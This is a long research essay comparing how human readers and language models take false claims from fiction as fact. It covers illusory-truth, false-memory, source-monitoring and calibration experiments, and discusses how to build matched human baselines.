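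Famous characters are an easy case, however, because many other texts describe Harry Potter as a character in a book. A passing mistake about Russian geography in an obscure novel is unlikely to be corrected elsewhere. A model could therefore correctly classify every character in the novel as invented and still learn the mistake as fact. Psychologists study this kind of error in readers, and a test of famous names can't detect it.

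*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares versions of BERT, an early language model, trained with and without novels. On Wikipedia text, the version trained on fiction was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could", and some of its worst predictions were of proper names. Training on fiction evidently changes what a model learns about language, and this affects its predictions even on factual text. The comparison measures word prediction, so it does not show whether the model picked up false claims from the novels.

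Models can learn invented content when it looks like ordinary web text. *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying* (2025) reports that training on such documents about made-up events improved models' answers to questions about those events. Some of its results suggest that the models may have relied on general patterns in the fictional data instead of the particular facts. The events were also separate from the real world, so the models had no older knowledge to replace.

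Nutter and colleagues also tested reality drift using something closer to the normal order of training, which provides better evidence. They mixed the synthetic documents with general text, trained an early checkpoint of Qwen3-14B on the mixture and only then carried out post-training. The false belief persisted, as the resulting model gave the invented company and its assistant a score of about 95%, compared with 53% for a control model. But its score for other made-up names was only 5 points above the control's, so severe drift is probably a side effect of training a finished assistant on a narrow set of documents. That would make it a poor guide to the effect of novels in pretraining.

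Narrow training leaves other marks that pretraining on varied text should not leave. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that such training creates strong biases in a model's internal activity, and that researchers can use them to work out what the training was about. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained on false claims about the approval of an ALS drug brought up the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made such intrusions less common.

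Pretraining also gives a model the chance to compare sources, which it doesn't get from documents that all agree. In an experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. Other training examples agreed with one outlet more often than with the other, and the models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer.

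Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether such experience changes what a model learns later. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements about who each alias stood for. They marked each statement with one of two meaningless strings of letters. One string marked only statements that matched the other training examples, and the other marked only statements that did not. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same two strings and no other evidence. The model made more use of the new statements marked with the reliable string.

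The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights. During the first stage, the model also learned some of the unreliable statements, even though this could worsen its predictions. In one test, new statements with an unfamiliar string influenced the model more than new statements with the reliable string. The researchers could not explain this result.

These results are compatible with the failure of warning labels, because learning what the strings meant in the alias experiment helped the model predict other training text. A warning at the top of a synthetic document helps much less in predicting the confidently written article below it, and thousands of such articles all push the weights in the same direction. Novels in pretraining may be closer to the alias experiment, because a model also trains on encyclopedias and news reports that contradict them.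 It could learn from this to take less factual information from text that reads like a story.

That is still a hypothesis, since neither experiment on source reliability used fiction. A direct test would train one model on novels containing false claims and another on reference articles containing the same claims, each mixed with a normal range of pretraining text. It would then compare both models' answers with those of a model trained without the claims. The claims would have to be passing details, such as a wrong capital for Russia, rather than famous fictional inventions.

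## People and models given the same memory and belief tests

No published experiment seems to have given people and language models the same story followed by the same quiz. Psychologists tested people with stories, and researchers who study premise leakage tested models with prompts. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that share one part of the reader's task. In some, the task is to judge whether a statement shown earlier is true. In others, it is to identify which words were on a list or who supplied a word. None of these experiments puts a false claim about the real world in a story, so they can't measure leakage in people or models. They do show how closely people and models still resemble each other when researchers look beyond the main result.

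### Four levels of likeness

If a model and a group of readers both make more errors after the story about the trip to Russia, they match in *direction*. They match in *size* if the increases are about the same, say 15 points each, and *item by item* if the same claims mislead both. They match in *confidence* if the model is as sure of its false answers as readers are of theirs, and if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as readers' confidence does.

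The easiest human result for a model to match is the direction in which errors change. An error rate can only rise, fall or stay the same, and researchers usually pick tests on which people's errors are known to rise. A model that gets worse for any reason will therefore appear to behave like people.

### Repeated statements

Psychologists call people's tendency to believe repeated statements the *illusory truth effect*. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in 1,000 British adults and 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3. The researchers wrote 100 statements for both groups, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first.

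Earlier exposure to a statement raised its truth rating on a six-point scale by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3, for statements that would otherwise have scored in the middle of the scale. It did not raise ratings of how interesting, important or cheerful the statements were in either case. For both people and GPT-3, the increase in truth ratings was larger for statements that would otherwise have been rated less true. The line fitted to the human data implies that a statement otherwise rated 2 gained about half a point, while one otherwise rated 5 gained almost nothing.

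The match in direction is therefore quite detailed, but the match in size is uncertain because the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.39 for people and from 0.22 to 0.95 for GPT-3. The differences are larger for individual statements. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it 6.0, or "definitely true". The participants had not seen these statements before, so the ratings reflect different starting beliefs and don't measure which statements gained most from repetition.

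GPT-3 keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so the researchers included its earlier ratings in the second prompt. People had no such reminder. GPT-3 could repeat its earlier answers, which may explain one result it shared with people. In both, rating a statement for truth the first time did not raise its truth rating the second time. The researchers also considered fine-tuning the model on the statements, but thought that would be more like asking people about facts they had learned at school.

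In a second experiment, Griffin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a mock news article that predicted a fall in purchasing power, and compared its responses with those of 7,286 people in an earlier study. The article was more persuasive to both when it blamed politicians and less persuasive when it blamed immigrants, a result that had surprised the original researchers. But the effects in GPT-3 were six to eight times as large. GPT-3 also did not reproduce the finding that blaming either group did more to make people willing to act if they felt economically and politically left behind.

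GPT-3 is a single, long-outdated model. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) reused the 100 statements with four newer models and told them to act as social media users. Each model read five feeds of four posts each, with one post appearing in every feed. It then rated the claim in that post and three new claims on a seven-point scale. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings from the models but tested no people.

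The four models behaved in four different ways:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (no reliable change) | 0.00 (no reliable change) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues consider Gemma the closest to people because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. But it also rated repeated claims as clearly more important and more cheerful, which the people in the 2023 experiment did not. In Qwen, repetition raised importance ratings more than truth ratings, which looks like a general bias toward familiar claims.

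When the researchers fitted the kind of line that Griffin and colleagues had used, Llama's boost for a mid-scale statement was 0.26 points, the same as people's. This match is weak evidence of similarity, because Llama had seen the claim five times and people only once, and the two rating scales had different lengths. Repetition also lowered Llama's sentiment ratings but not people's.

Differences in the other posts in the feed accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the claims themselves (24%). A model's leakage rate for a false claim might therefore change a good deal if the claim appeared in a different story. Running the same feed again gave practically identical ratings, so hundreds of thousands of ratings from four models provide much less information than the same number from different people would.

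### Words that were never on the list

Psychologists can also produce false memories with lists of related words. After reading "bed, rest, pillow, dream", many people say that the list included "sleep". The missing word is called a *lure*. Remembering it is a plausible mistake, like the errors in the reading experiments, but the question here is about what was on the list, not what is true.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words made up of eight such sets. It recognized every word on the list, even after solving arithmetic problems. It also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of unrelated words, which the researchers count as a human-like false memory. Each set has only one lure, so 11.4% is about one lure per test, and the six-point difference depends on very few words. Two smaller open models, Mistral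 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure.

People accepted far more related lures than models did in *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 54 open models with published human results on 13 psychological tasks, including this one. People accepted 76.5% of the lures and about 31% of unrelated words, while the models accepted 45.1% and about 29%. Relatedness therefore raised the error rate by about 46 percentage points in people and 16 in models.

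Many of those models were bad at the task. Among the 21 that recognized listed words reliably more often than unrelated ones, the average difference from people shrank from 29 points to 6, with an interval from −11 to 18. The error may well be about as large in these models as in people. It clearly isn't in GPT-4.1, which did the task almost perfectly, though the two studies used different procedures. Being good at the task evidently doesn't bring a model closer to the human error rate.

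A warning about the lures reduced their acceptance by about 5 points in both models and people. General warnings also had little effect on readers of stories.

Even a system that doesn't answer questions can come close to the human rate of false memory. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) uses an embedding model, which places words with similar meanings close together. If a lure (a related word that wasn't on the list) counts as "remembered" whenever it is close enough to the listed words, the rate is 58.3%, against about 55% for people. The researchers chose the cut-off so that no unrelated word would count. People accept unrelated words fairly often, at least in the data that Hou and colleagues used, so the model resembles people on lures but not on unrelated words. The human figure is also much lower than the 76.5% in *CogBattery*, so this test has no single human rate either.

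### How memory is arranged

Most of these tests leave the list in the model's prompt, where the model can read it again, so they test something closer to looking things up than remembering them. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found that six open models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven.

Models still make errors when the text is available to them. In another task in *CogBattery*, models recalled 13.5 of 16 listed words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people. On the recognition test, however, models wrongly accepted 28% of the words that weren't on the list, compared with 4% for people. The list was still in the prompt, so forgetting can't explain these errors.

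In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) varied how much a model has to keep track of. They tested *reality monitoring*, the part of source monitoring that separates what a person imagined from what they saw or heard. Six models worked with word pairs from an earlier study of people. For some pairs, the model received both words and copied the second. For others, it received only the first word and generated the second. It then had to identify whether the second word was supplied or its own.

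When this question came in the same trial, the models identified their own words 100% of the time. They did less well on supplied words, mainly because some models had not copied them correctly. In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 trials before the first question about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified only 38% of their own words and 76% of the supplied ones.

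People show the same bias on these materials, often saying that they saw a word they had only imagined. But the models showed it under only one arrangement. When the question came within the trial, they never mistook their own words for supplied ones, and all their mistakes were supplied words they took for their own. When they received feedback throughout the longer task, they correctly identified the source of 57% of both kinds of word and showed no bias on average.

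A model that always answered "supplied" would get every supplied word right and every word of its own wrong, so the 76% doesn't show good memory for supplied words either. One version of Gemma came close to this, misjudging all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Without feedback, accuracy averaged over both kinds of word was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only Llama 3.3 70B could clearly tell the two kinds apart. People usually do much better than chance on similar tasks, so most of the models shared the human bias but were less able to tell the words apart.

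Ranjan and colleagues call their comparison with people qualitative because the human studies differed in design and number of trials. The effect of the delay is also somewhat uncertain. The earlier pairs were part of the same conversation, so a model should have had access to them. But the researchers left the context length at the software's default, and the longest conversations may have exceeded it.

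The bias also doesn't closely match what happens with fiction. Readers who pick up a false fact from a story tend to think they already knew it, so they treat outside information as their own. In the word-pair task, people and models did roughly the reverse, treating their own information as if it came from outside.

One task in *CogBattery* is closer to fiction, because participants read short stories and then say who provided a piece of information. The models, which still had the stories in their prompts, were more accurate than people. Both were slightly less accurate when the story quoted a speaker directly than when it reported the speech indirectly. But the questions are only about the story, so they don't show whether a model would repeat the story's claims as fact.

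*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) shows even more directly that the arrangement of memory matters. The researchers studied two models that each keep two records of the prompt, a cache for looking up individual words and a running summary of fixed size. They gave the models a list of words related to "sleep" that did not include "sleep" itself, deleted one of the records and asked whether "sleep" had been on the list. The models correctly said no when they had only the cache, but wrongly said yes much more often when they had only the summary. They also tended to accept "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight". Psychologists have found errors of this kind in people too.

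Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, which could cause some of the errors. Still, with the same weights, the model made or avoided the human-like mistake depending on which record was left. Researchers who compare models with readers should therefore decide in advance whether the story stays in the prompt and how much text comes between the story and the quiz. Otherwise they could produce or avoid a human-like result just by changing the set-up.

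Models trained on a text can be tested without it in the prompt. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, models trained on misleading posts about Australian bushfires said in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. More than half of those answers left out the number given in the posts, 183. The researchers compare this to people, who remember the gist of what they read for longer than the exact details. The comparison covers only the direction of the effect, and it relies on published research about human memory rather than on a test of people who read the same posts.

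### Confidence in right and wrong answers

*CogBattery* compares people's and models' confidence on French general knowledge questions with two possible answers. On average, the models were right less often than people (66% against 72%) but reported more confidence (86% against 79%). Only 21 of the 54 models were both less accurate and more confident than people.

A better measure is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer are picked at random, people's confidence is higher for the right one about 71% of the time. For the models, it was 57%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The difference was small among the nine largest models, though the estimate for them is imprecise.

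The result also depends on how a model's confidence is measured. Hou and colleagues looked at the probability each model gave its chosen answer instead of the confidence it stated in words. In the 41 models with enough data, this probability was higher for the right answer 76% of the time, slightly better than people. A comparison based only on stated confidence would therefore miss most of the useful information that models contain about their own accuracy.

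The word-pair experiments found an even weaker connection between confidence and accuracy. When the questions about sources came later, the models were on average no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. People in the earlier study were likewise just as sure of their wrong judgements about imagined words as of their right ones. On the shorter version of the task, feedback made Llama 3.3 70B slightly better at telling the two kinds of word apart, but the model became more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

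None of these experiments measured confidence in a false fact that came from a story. To measure this, researchers would have to ask people and models how sure they were of each quiz answer, then compare their confidence in wrong answers taken from the story with their confidence in other wrong answers.

### Which items cause the errors

Two groups can show the same effect on a test and still make mostly different mistakes. In the *n-back* task, participants see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. When that letter was two places back, both people and models were more likely to report a false match for a lure, a letter that had appeared recently but in the wrong place. But the models also reported matches for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people, and were barely more likely to accept a true match than a lure. The shared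 effect of lures is therefore little evidence of how the models were doing the task.

The table shows which levels of likeness the main memory and belief experiments cover.

| Experiment | Human data | Direction | Size | Item by item | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin and colleagues, repeated statements | 1,000 people, same statements | Same | Twice as large in GPT-3, but uncertain | Only for ratings before repetition | No |
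| Bouleimen and colleagues, repeated statements | None of their own | Same for truth in three of four models | No matched comparison | No | No |
| Cao and colleagues, word lists | Published studies | Same in one of three models | No matched comparison | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues, word lists | Published study | Same on average | About a third as large on average | Only by type of word | Only on another task |
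| Ranjan and colleagues, own and supplied words | Published study, same materials | Same after a delay without feedback | Qualitative only | No | Qualitative only |

Researchers have compared individual errors more closely on tasks other than memory and belief tests. In everyday reasoning, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that one model's answers often agreed with individual people's as closely as those people agreed with each other. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the wrong answers that people and reasoning models gave to visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a hidden rule, and the researchers searched for small changes to it that would produce a given wrong answer. They found such changes for about half of the people's errors and about half of the models'. Both people and models tended to use rules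 that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples.

Wrong answers on a quiz after a story could be just as informative. If people who miss the question about Russia's capital mostly write "St. Petersburg", but a model that misses it names another city, they have failed in different ways even if their error rates are equal.

But a model can match people item by item because it has learned which errors people make. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) tested this with optical illusions, measuring how many more errors people and models made when an image's context was misleading than when it was helpful. In their own answers, the models Opus, Sol and Gemini showed 1%, 8% and 20% of the effect found in people. When they were asked to estimate how many people each image would fool, their estimates reproduced 76%, 65% and 85% of that effect. These estimates also correlated much more strongly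 with which images mislead people (0.66 to 0.76) than the models' own errors did (0.10 to 0.30).

Telling Gemini to answer as a young adult raised its illusion effect from 20% to 84% of the human effect, and its errors then occurred mostly on the images that mislead people. It was presumably using information about the illusions to give the answers a person would, rather than perceiving the images differently. The same instruction barely changed the answers of Opus and Sol.

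A serious problem with tests borrowed from psychology is that models' training data probably includes descriptions of them. The standard word lists have been in print since 1995, and researchers have written about the illusory truth effect since 1977. A model trained on text about the St. Petersburg story might give the expected wrong answer because it recognizes the experiment. Bouleimen and colleagues also told their models to act as social media users, which could prompt a model to imitate how such users respond. A fair test would need to use a new story with false claims that no published study has used, and ask the model to answer as itself.

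## Whether the human and model rates can be put on one scale

No one has yet given people and models the same story and quiz, so comparing them requires finding a common scale for figures from separate experiments. Converting the human figures takes only a subtraction and a division, but the published model figures mostly lack the information needed for each step.

### The human figure

Rapp and colleagues found that students misjudged 29.39% of statements after false claims in "The Kidnapping" and 14.45% after an unrelated story.

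leakage effect = 29.39 − 14.45 = 14.94 percentage points

Without the false claims, students would have been right 85.55% of the time. The effect as a share of the judgements that would otherwise have been right is therefore:

14.94 ÷ 85.55 = 0.175, or about 17.5%

One way to interpret the 17.5% is to assume that the story either makes a reader answer wrongly or has no effect on the answer. To raise the error rate from 14.45% to 29.39%, the story would have to cause a wrong answer about one time in six. This is a net figure from two separate groups of students, so we can't tell from it which judgements changed. If the false claims also prompted some readers to think harder and answer correctly, the story misled readers on more than 17.5% of answers.

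Whether the model or the students look worse can depend on the scale. Suppose a model misjudges 1% of the same statements without the story and 5% with it. Its leakage effect is 4 points, and it loses about 4% of the answers it would otherwise get right, so on both scales it does much better than the students. But its error rate has risen fivefold, while theirs doubled. Ratios tend to make well-informed models look suggestible because these models make so few errors without the story. The difference in error rates or the share of right answers lost is a better basis for comparison, since both reflect how many extra wrong answers the story causes.

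### Three model figures that look comparable

Three figures from the model experiments could be mistaken for equivalents of the human figure. Sutradhar and Roger measured a belief rate of 0.09 when they put a false statement in a model's prompt. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that models trained on documents labelled as fictional identified the claims as fictional about 9% of the time. In Nutter and colleagues' reality drift experiments, a trained model gave Harry Potter a 55% probability of being real.

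| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Rate without the premise | Test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.39% (readers) | Wrong judgements | Judgements about claims the story got wrong | 14.45%, after an unrelated story | True or false, by pressing a key |
| 0.09 (false statement in the prompt) | Answers that use the statement without naming the prompt as the source | All answers | Not subtracted | Written answers |
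| 9% (labelled training documents) | Answers that call the claim fictional | Answers to questions about the claims | No score for the untrained model | Written answers |
| 55% (Harry Potter) | Nothing: it is a probability | The combined probability of "real" and "fictional" | 1%, before training | Next word after a fixed opening |

The model's 9% and the readers' 17.5% are scored differently, so it would be meaningless to divide them and conclude that the model leaks about half as much as a reader. A student who presses the "true" key cannot add that she got the idea from the story, so the closest model figure would include every answer that goes along with the false statement, whether or not it names its source. On a similar test, Sutradhar and Roger put that figure at 30%, and their rule about naming the source cut it to 8%. That 22-point difference is larger than the whole human effect.

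The model's 30% is close to the readers' 29.39% only by coincidence, because the model's figure comes from 640 answers about 80 generated statements, which the prompt labelled as facts. Half of the readers' 29.39% would have been there even without the false claims.

Penman's 9% is the average rate at which models trained on labelled documents called the claims fictional, so a lower number is worse. The remaining 91% isn't an error rate, because it would include any answer that neither asserted the claim nor called it fictional. The rate ranged from 0% for one set of claims to 22% for the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint. Models trained on the same kinds of documents without labels averaged about 15%. That comparison shows the labels didn't help, but it doesn't measure how much the documents changed the models' answers.

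The Harry Potter figure does have a baseline, 1%, and subtracting it gives 54 points. But the training documents never mentioned Harry Potter, so no premise about him could have leaked. The baseline was also measured before the model had any extra training. A model trained on the same amount of neutral text would be a closer match to the readers' control.

Researchers can sometimes convert one kind of score into another. In the human version of a test of visual reasoning, people passed once they made seven correct decisions in a row, while machines received an accuracy score after training on up to 10,000 images. *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019) converts a machine's accuracy into its chance of passing the human test. A machine that is right 90% of the time has only a 48% chance of getting any particular seven decisions right.

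That conversion was possible because people and machines made the same kind of decision about the same puzzles. No formula can convert the probability of the word "real" into a rate of wrong judgements about seat belts. To compare leakage, researchers need to give people and models the same test and collect new answers.

### What a matched test would hold equal

Giving people and models the same experiment is becoming easier. *CogGym* (2026) converts experiments from more than 30 laboratories into a common format that researchers can give to both models and online participants. An experiment with a story, some puzzles and a quiz could use such a format. But identical materials don't guarantee identical conditions, and researchers need to set at least six conditions deliberately.

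| Condition | Choice | Bias if ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Known items | Use claims that both people and the model judge correctly without the story | Whichever side knows fewer of the facts looks easier to mislead |
| Fiction label | Give both the same sentence, such as "This is a short story" | The side with the stronger warning may look more careful than it is |
| Exposures | Present each claim once, then repeat the test with more exposures | The side that meets the claim more often looks more suggestible |
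| Delay | Put the same puzzles between story and quiz | People have time to forget, while the model answers straight after the story |
| Access to the text | Test with and without the story available, and report the results separately | Rereading passes for memory |
| Instructions | Tell both to answer by what is true in everyday life | Correct answers about the story's world count as leakage |

Choosing known items takes care. When Rapp and colleagues first asked students which version of each claim was more accurate, only 21% chose the supposedly correct version of one claim. The researchers replaced that claim and two others. Researchers should check a model's knowledge separately, by asking it each question many times, in different wordings and without the story. Some correct answers will be guesses, so the selected items still need a control group.

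The answer key can also be wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine common tests of AI systems. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 73% on a test of reasoning about scenarios that break the ordinary rules of the world, which is close to reasoning about fiction. Counting every disagreement as a human error would understate human accuracy and make the human baseline easier for a model to match.

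Labels differ in how much they deny. One of the notices on the training documents in Penman's experiments states that the events never happened and that the scenario is entirely imaginary. A novel's cover doesn't deny its contents so broadly. A model that accepts a claim despite such a notice is making a different mistake from a reader who trusts the geography in a novel, because the notice directly denied the claim.

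Delay has no exact equivalent for a model, because nothing happens to it between inputs. The seven and a half minutes that students spent on puzzles would have to be replaced by the text of the puzzles, placed between the story and the quiz. If a model is trained on the story, the result depends largely on how many documents the experimenter chooses to use.

The unrelated statements on the quiz can also affect the rates. In the original experiment, all 16 were false urban legends. Students could have done well on them by rejecting anything that had not been in the story, a habit that would also have led them to accept the story's claims. A model that sees the whole quiz in one prompt could pick up the same pattern. Researchers could avoid this by asking the model each question in a new conversation, but they can't do that with people. People and models should therefore both get the balanced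 quiz that Rapp and colleagues later switched to, in which half of the 24 unrelated statements were true.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a participant, because 28 students differ in their knowledge and habits, while 28 runs of one model share the same weights. Ying and colleagues recommend using similar numbers of people and model samples and comparing the spread of their answers, not just the averages. For leakage, this would show whether the false claims are accepted mostly by a few readers or whether most readers accept a small number of them.

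### Should people be allowed to look back?

A model with the story in its prompt can use every word of it, but the students answered from memory. Letting people keep the story would give both sides the same information, though they might use it differently. The model processes the whole prompt whenever it answers, whereas people might not look back at the story, since a general knowledge quiz gives them little reason to. Printing the relevant passage beside each question would put people in a position closer to the model's.

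The effect on the human error rate is hard to predict. Readers who see that the claim comes from a character might remember not to trust it. But they would also see the false answer again, and might think the experimenter wants them to use it.

The closest evidence comes from the students who corrected the story as they read it. Measured against the same 14.45% control, their leakage effect was about 4 points, or 4.7% of the judgements that would otherwise have been right. But these students also took the quiz from memory, so the result shows the benefit of checking a text while reading it, not of having it available during the quiz.

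The right comparison depends on the research question. To test whether a chatbot can safely answer factual questions while working on a long document, researchers should compare it with people who have the document open, because people would do the job that way. To study memory, they should compare readers who no longer have the story with a model that no longer has it either. Deleting the story from the prompt isn't enough, because the model then retains nothing of it and the leakage effect must be zero.

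A model can carry a claim from fiction into later conversations through notes as well as training. For example, a chatbot might save a note after one conversation and read it in the next. The note might say that the capital of Russia is St. Petersburg but leave out that a fictional character said so. This would resemble a reader remembering a claim but not its source, and researchers could test it without changing the model's weights.

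### How often researchers collect a human baseline

Most tests of language models don't include a human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced such tests at leading conferences. Only 32.4% compared the results with human performance. The detailed tally lists 146 "yes" and 305 "no" answers, six more than the number of papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

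These percentages are approximate because the experts did not always agree. Two of them coded each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For human baselines, the experts coded only whether a paper gave one, so the share of papers with a well-matched baseline may be much smaller than a third.

Bean and colleagues recommend that if a test requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, researchers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. This applies well to leakage, because researchers can test the knowledge separately by asking the same questions without the story.

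*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe the resources human participants had during a test. In a leakage study, that would include whether participants could still see the story. *STREAM* also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. That option suits reality drift, which has no obvious human counterpart.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) warn in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such comparisons. Their case studies come from vision, but the risk applies here too. Researchers who start with an error they know people make will look for that error in models, and may miss errors that people don't make.

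### Is human-level error good enough?

If a matched test found the same 17.5% rate in a model as in the students, someone could reasonably argue that this is acceptable. Readers, teachers and journalists all make mistakes, and institutions cope with them through checks such as editors and second opinions. If a model makes no more mistakes than the people it replaces, those checks may be enough. Refusing to use it would also deprive people of help that is no less reliable than what they have now.

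A standard stricter than the human rate could also have drawbacks, because a model trained never to carry fictional premises into factual answers might fail to follow premises that a novelist or a planner wants it to use. A human rate is at least a measured threshold, while a demand for zero errors may be impossible to meet.

The weakness of this argument is that the students' task differed from the model's, since a student's wrong key press misled nobody else. The most relevant human baseline would come from people who knew that someone would act on their answers.

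Whether a model passes can also depend on which readers it is compared with. Ordinary readers got wrong 17.5% of the judgements they would otherwise have got right, while readers who corrected the text got 4.7% wrong. A model that got 10% wrong would do better than the first group and worse than the second. For a model that people consult for facts, the readers who corrected the text are the better comparison, because users expect some care from a source of information.

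The number of people who rely on a model also matters. A reader who gets Russia's capital wrong might mislead a few friends. If a model answers a million factual questions a day while working with fiction, even a 1% leakage effect adds 10,000 wrong answers a day. A small improvement is therefore much more valuable in a model than in a single reader, and it justifies spending more on prevention, even though the model is no worse than a million people with the same error rate.

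The strongest objection is that one model can give the same wrong answer to everyone. Suppose each reader has a 17.5% chance of being misled about a claim, independently of other readers. If someone asks two of them, the chance that both are wrong is about 3%. A model that learned 17.5% of a set of false claims in training and always repeats them would have the same average error rate, but asking it again, or asking a friend who uses the same model, wouldn't reduce the risk.

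In practice, the difference between separate human errors and shared model errors is less sharp. Readers of the same bestseller are not independent, since a plausible mistake will mislead many of them at once. A model misled by a story in one user's prompt won't necessarily repeat the error to users who never supplied that story. A shared error can also be easier to notice and correct than thousands of errors held by individual people. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, however, models trained on corrections still acted on some false claims that they no longer stated.

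Researchers can measure how often a model repeats the same answer. Sutradhar and Roger's average belief rate of 0.09 could mean that the model goes wrong 9% of the time on every statement, or every time on 9% of the statements. Asking again would usually reveal the error in the first case but never in the second. Any leakage rate used as a safety standard should therefore come with results for each claim.

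Another kind of standard doesn't depend on human error rates. Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, argues that a work's being fictional undermines the justification for beliefs based on its statements. Such a belief can amount to knowledge only if something overcomes that problem, such as good evidence that the author checked the geography. If Stokke is right, a reader who believes the line about St. Petersburg just because it was in the story has made a mistake in reasoning, no matter how many other readers do the same. A developer could similarly require a model to have some support besides the story for a factual answer.

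The human rate is the right target for one use, simulating people. Ying and colleagues note that human-like systems can help researchers do this, for instance to get feedback on a pilot study. A model standing in for the readers of "The Kidnapping" should misjudge about 29% of the statements. But Ying and colleagues also point out that copying human errors may be counterproductive when a task has correct answers. For a model that answers factual questions, the human rate works better as a minimum requirement. Doing worse than careful readers would be a good reason not to rely on the model, but matching them would not show how much harm its remaining errors cause.

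## Whether a shared error points to a shared cause

If people and models repeat a story's errors for the same reason, developers could use thirty years of research on readers to decide which remedies to try first. For example, general warnings would be unlikely to help, but checking each claim probably would. If the reasons differ, a remedy that works on readers might do nothing for a model.

### From the same answer to the same process

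The argument for a shared cause has two premises:

1. People and language models both use false claims from fiction as fact.
2. If two systems make the same error, the same process produces it in both.

If people and models make the same error, and a shared error always has a shared cause, then one process explains the error in both. The first premise is roughly right, although most of the evidence about models comes from bare assertions and suppositions. The second is false as a general rule, because even two readers of the same story can make the same error for different reasons. Asked for the capital of Russia, one reader writes "St. Petersburg" because she never knew the answer, while another writes it because the story is fresh in her mind, even though she knows the capital is Moscow.

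Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise the second premise as it appears in neuroscience, where researchers use artificial networks to explain the brain. They describe two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Someone who took apart the one with the microchip would learn nothing about the cogs in the other. Very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*.

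Guest and Martin accept that if a model works the way people do, its behaviour should match theirs. But they object that researchers often infer a matching mechanism from matching behaviour, a mistake called affirming the consequent. Researchers also tend to treat behaviour as evidence about mechanism only when it matches. When a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon, they usually conclude that it needs different training and keep using it as a model of human vision. Anyone who treats a 15-point leakage effect in a model as a sign of a shared cause should be equally ready to treat a 40-point effect as a sign against one.

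One reply is that scientists rarely claim this kind of proof, and that a match can still make a shared cause more likely, just as a wet pavement makes it more likely that it has rained. Guest and Martin answer that an argument from probability still needs a true premise about how the model relates to the thing it is meant to explain. The appeal to probability is reasonable, but it doesn't help much with leakage. A match is good evidence for a shared cause only if it would be surprising without one. Any system that uses what it has just read will sometimes use something false, so this match is unsurprising even without a shared cause.

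Even among language models, the answer "St. Petersburg" can have at least three causes. If the story is in the prompt, the parts of the model that copy words from earlier text can outweigh the parts that supply stored knowledge. If the model has been trained on thousands of documents, its stored knowledge has changed. And a model that recognises the experiment from its training text may give the answer that people are known to give. Deleting the story from the prompt would fix only the first problem.

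A process can also be sufficient to cause an error without being necessary for it, a distinction Funke and colleagues stress in their work on vision. Earlier researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones, but the case study by Funke and colleagues indicates that feedback may not be necessary. Similarly, forgetting where a claim came from could be enough to mislead a reader, yet a model could repeat the claim even when its input includes the source.

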